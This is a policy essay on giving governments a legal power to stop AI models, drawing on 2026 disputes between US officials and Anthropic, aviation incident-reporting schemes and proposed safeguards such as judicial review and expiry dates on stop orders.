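Governments can misuse a power to stop models, and one judge has already found that officials probably punished Anthropic for its views. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, a category meant for saboteurs and foreign spies. The president told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told military contractors to cut ties with it. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin blocked all three measures and called punishing the company for bringing public scrutiny to the dispute "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Mondaq's *The Orwell Card*. Her ruling was preliminary, and the government appealed.

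This history made the June order look more like retaliation. Hegseth celebrated it, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. That does not prove retaliation, since a different department issued the order and lifted it after 18 days. But the issuing department had not published its reasons, so retaliation was hard to rule out. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that officials could have ended the speculation by explaining the threat and saying whether other models posed it too.

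Even if legislators refuse to pass a stop power, officials like these can use other means, as they did when they used procurement rules and export controls against Anthropic. A statute could replace such improvised methods with a single procedure that requires a defined trigger and written reasons. The courts also offered some protection in the Pentagon case. Mayrell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now* that by 6 April the government had told the court that it had withdrawn its instructions and restored agencies' access to Anthropic's products.

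Officials might also want to use a model themselves. Forethought counts heads of state among the people who could use AI to seize power, and a president with exclusive access to a lab's best model would have the same advantage as the lab's chief executive and would also command an army. The power to stop a model need not give the government that access, provided legislators keep it separate from any power to direct how the model is used.

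### Agencies that serve the companies they oversee

An agency is captured when it comes to serve the companies it regulates. Ordinary career moves can cause this without bribery. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the working group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out the approach that SB 53 follows. He then helped write a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing that law. By 18 November 2026, when California's governor released proposals for stronger powers, Cuéllar was Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and gave CalMatters the company's response. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly, but agencies and labs hire from the same small group of specialists.

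Private auditors face a more direct conflict of interest because they depend on labs for work. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's register of AI auditors, raised this problem in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

Giving a captured agency the power to stop models would do more harm if a lab could persuade it to stop competitors than if capture only made it passive. A passive agency would leave the power unused, and the public would be about as well protected as it is now. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, questions whether governments should intervene in model releases at all, because captured regulators might let only a few models through. The June order began with a report from Amazon, which sells its own models but also stood to lose money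 as an investor in Anthropic.

One protection is to require the agency to test whether other available models can do the same thing. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, which are methods of bypassing a model's safeguards, starts with how far the method takes a user beyond existing tools. If officials had applied that test in June, they would have had to explain why they restricted Fable 5 but not the other eight models.

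### What aviation learned about reporting

Companies might also tell an agency less if the agency could use their reports to stop their work. Aviation regulators have dealt with this problem for fifty years. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

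The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no authority over pilots, began receiving the reports instead. NASA removes names before it shares its findings. The FAA does not use the reports to punish the people who file them, unless they involve crimes or accidents. It also waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. NASA has received roughly two million reports.

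Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected them from punishment, except for gross negligence or deliberate violations. It also made it an offence not to report. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The new duty to report must explain part of the increase, and more reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Still, fear of punishment had probably kept many controllers quiet.

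Neither country took away its regulator's powers. American pilots have a reason to report partly because the FAA can punish them and promises not to if they come forward. This supports separating the office that receives reports from the one that gives orders, rather than leaving both without power. A neutral body could collect engineers' accounts of honest mistakes and pass on the lessons without names. Deliberate misuse would not be protected, just as NASA refers pilots' reports of crimes to the Justice Department with the names attached.

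Anonymity would be harder to protect in an AI lab than in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but if only four people know about a chief executive's project, removing a name conceals very little. Pilots also mostly report their own errors, while an engineer would be reporting the boss and could still be fired even with immunity from a regulator.

### Disclosure first, powers later

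Legislators who act early may write rules that age badly. *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that AI laws become outdated almost immediately, even when legislatures pass them quickly. The June order is a small example of the harm haste can do. Anthropic's new classifier made Fable 5 less useful for routine coding to block a technique that, by the company's account, gave attackers nothing new.

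*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report that Ziosi wrote with twelve colleagues, responds to this problem by putting disclosure first. The report describes an evidence dilemma in which governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too soon and may leave society exposed if they wait. Under its approach, labs design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the labs' claims. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better laws. The report treats SB 53 as a first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

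This argument is strong for technical standards, because nobody yet knows the best way to test a model for dangerous capabilities, and a rule that fixed one method in 2026 could be useless by 2028. But verification is still weak. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, points out that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

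The events of 2026 partly support the Carnegie approach, because evidence did lead to a proposal for stronger powers. Four months after the Hugging Face breach, California's advisers recommended a power to shut models down, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". However, SB 53 did not produce the most important evidence. The breach fell below the law's reporting threshold, and the companies disclosed it voluntarily. A leader misusing a model would not disclose it, so legislators might see no evidence until the scheme had succeeded.

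Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a leader attempts misuse which a stop power would have prevented. If legislators wait four years for better evidence, the chance of at least one such attempt is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. The 5 per cent is only an illustration, but it shows that risk accumulates while legislators wait, and better laws cannot later undo harm already done. The California report of 2025 similarly warned that the opportunity to establish effective governance "may not remain open indefinitely", as quoted in Time's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*.

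Legislators could immediately pass a narrow law letting an agency suspend a project if the lab refuses to show its logs, and leave testing methods open while they gather evidence. The agency could recognise a refusal even while the science of AI risk is unsettled. The law could expire after three years unless renewed, which would give legislators a set date to correct any mistakes.

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* proposes another compromise, in which regulators could pause a model before release but not interfere with training or testing. That would protect research, but it would not cover any model that a lab never meant to release.

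### Safeguards on a stop order

Several safeguards could make a stop power harder to abuse, though each has a cost.

| Safeguard | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A judge must approve the order first | The agency has to show evidence to someone it does not control | Hours or days of delay |
| A judge reviews the order after it takes effect | The lab gets a hearing, and the agency can still act at once | A wrongful stop does some harm before the hearing |
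| Orders lapse unless the agency renews them | The agency has to make its case again | Renewal may become routine, or a dangerous project may resume |
| The agency must notify legislators of both parties | Political opponents learn of an order that might be partisan | More people who could leak secrets |
| Several bodies can stop a model, but none can take control of it | A leader cannot escape by capturing one agency | More mistaken stops |

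California's proposed shutdown order would take effect immediately, and a court would review it later. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order when the danger had passed and investigate each case afterwards, according to UA.News. Later review suits an emergency better than requiring a court's approval first, but a judge should hear the case within days. Otherwise an agency could do most of the damage it intended before anyone examined its reasons. Requiring approval first makes more sense for an order that would stop a whole lab.

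An expiry date shifts the burden of delay from the developer to the government. The controls on Fable 5 lasted until the department chose to lift them, so Anthropic had to negotiate while its customers waited. A 14-day order would have ended on 26 June unless officials had justified a new one. Judges should also review any request for renewal, because an agency that can approve its own requests will find renewal easy.

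American law already requires presidents to inform congressional leaders of both parties about covert intelligence operations. Under a similar rule for stop orders, legislators could not cancel an order, but they could hold hearings and cut budgets. At the July budget hearing where members questioned Kessler about the Fable 5 order, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the export control bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement. The bureau had reason to listen to these members because it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

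Letting several agencies stop a model makes it less likely that misuse will be missed. If three independent agencies each had a 60 per cent chance of stopping a case of misuse, the chance that at least one would stop it would be 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. But if each also had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly stopping an honest project, the combined chance of a mistaken stop would be almost 6 per cent. Such a system therefore needs quick review and orders that each cover a single project. It also makes it harder to protect a lab through capture, since the lab's leaders would have to win over all three agencies, but someone who wanted to harass a rival would need to win over only one.

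Under a law with these safeguards, an agency that learned on a Friday evening of a chief executive's locked logs could order the lab to preserve them and suspend the project for 14 days. It would inform legislators of both parties on Saturday and defend the order before a judge by Tuesday. If the project were legitimate, the lab would lose a few days' work on it. If a president had ordered the suspension to punish a critic, the judge and the opposition would know within four days.

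### Stopping a model and directing its use

A power to stop lets officials order a halt to a model or to one of its uses, while a power to direct lets them decide what the model does, who may use it or which guardrails it has. Stopping a model wrongly can cause large financial losses and interrupt useful work, but directing it wrongly could give an official the same capabilities that make a lab's leader dangerous. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the power to direct, because officials wanted the company to remove its limits on surveillance and weapons.

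One power can turn into the other during negotiations. The June order only restricted access, but Anthropic regained it after changing its safeguards and offering the government staff, computing power and early use of future models. Some of these commitments built on earlier cooperation, and many were reasonable. But an agency that can keep a lab's main product off the market can ask for almost anything in return. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for sharing models before release.

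A statute could limit this bargaining. It could require every condition for lifting a stop order to address the danger that justified the order, and require the agency to publish the conditions with sensitive details removed. It could also forbid officials to use a stop order to obtain a copy of the model's weights, to run the model for the government's own purposes, or to demand that a lab remove safeguards. Agencies could still offer to buy access by contract, and a lab could refuse.

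Inspectors would sometimes need to run the model, so the boundary is not perfect. They could run it on the lab's machines, with logs open to both the lab and a second public body. Intelligence agencies should not do the testing, because they have their own uses for a model that finds weaknesses in software. The Financial Times reported in June that the National Security Agency was already using Mythos for offensive cyberattacks, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

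An order that stops a model because it is too dangerous should normally cover government users too. If officials could suspend everyone else's access and keep their own, each stop order would increase the state's exclusive control of the most capable systems. Exceptions for urgent defensive work might be necessary, but a judge could approve them one at a time.
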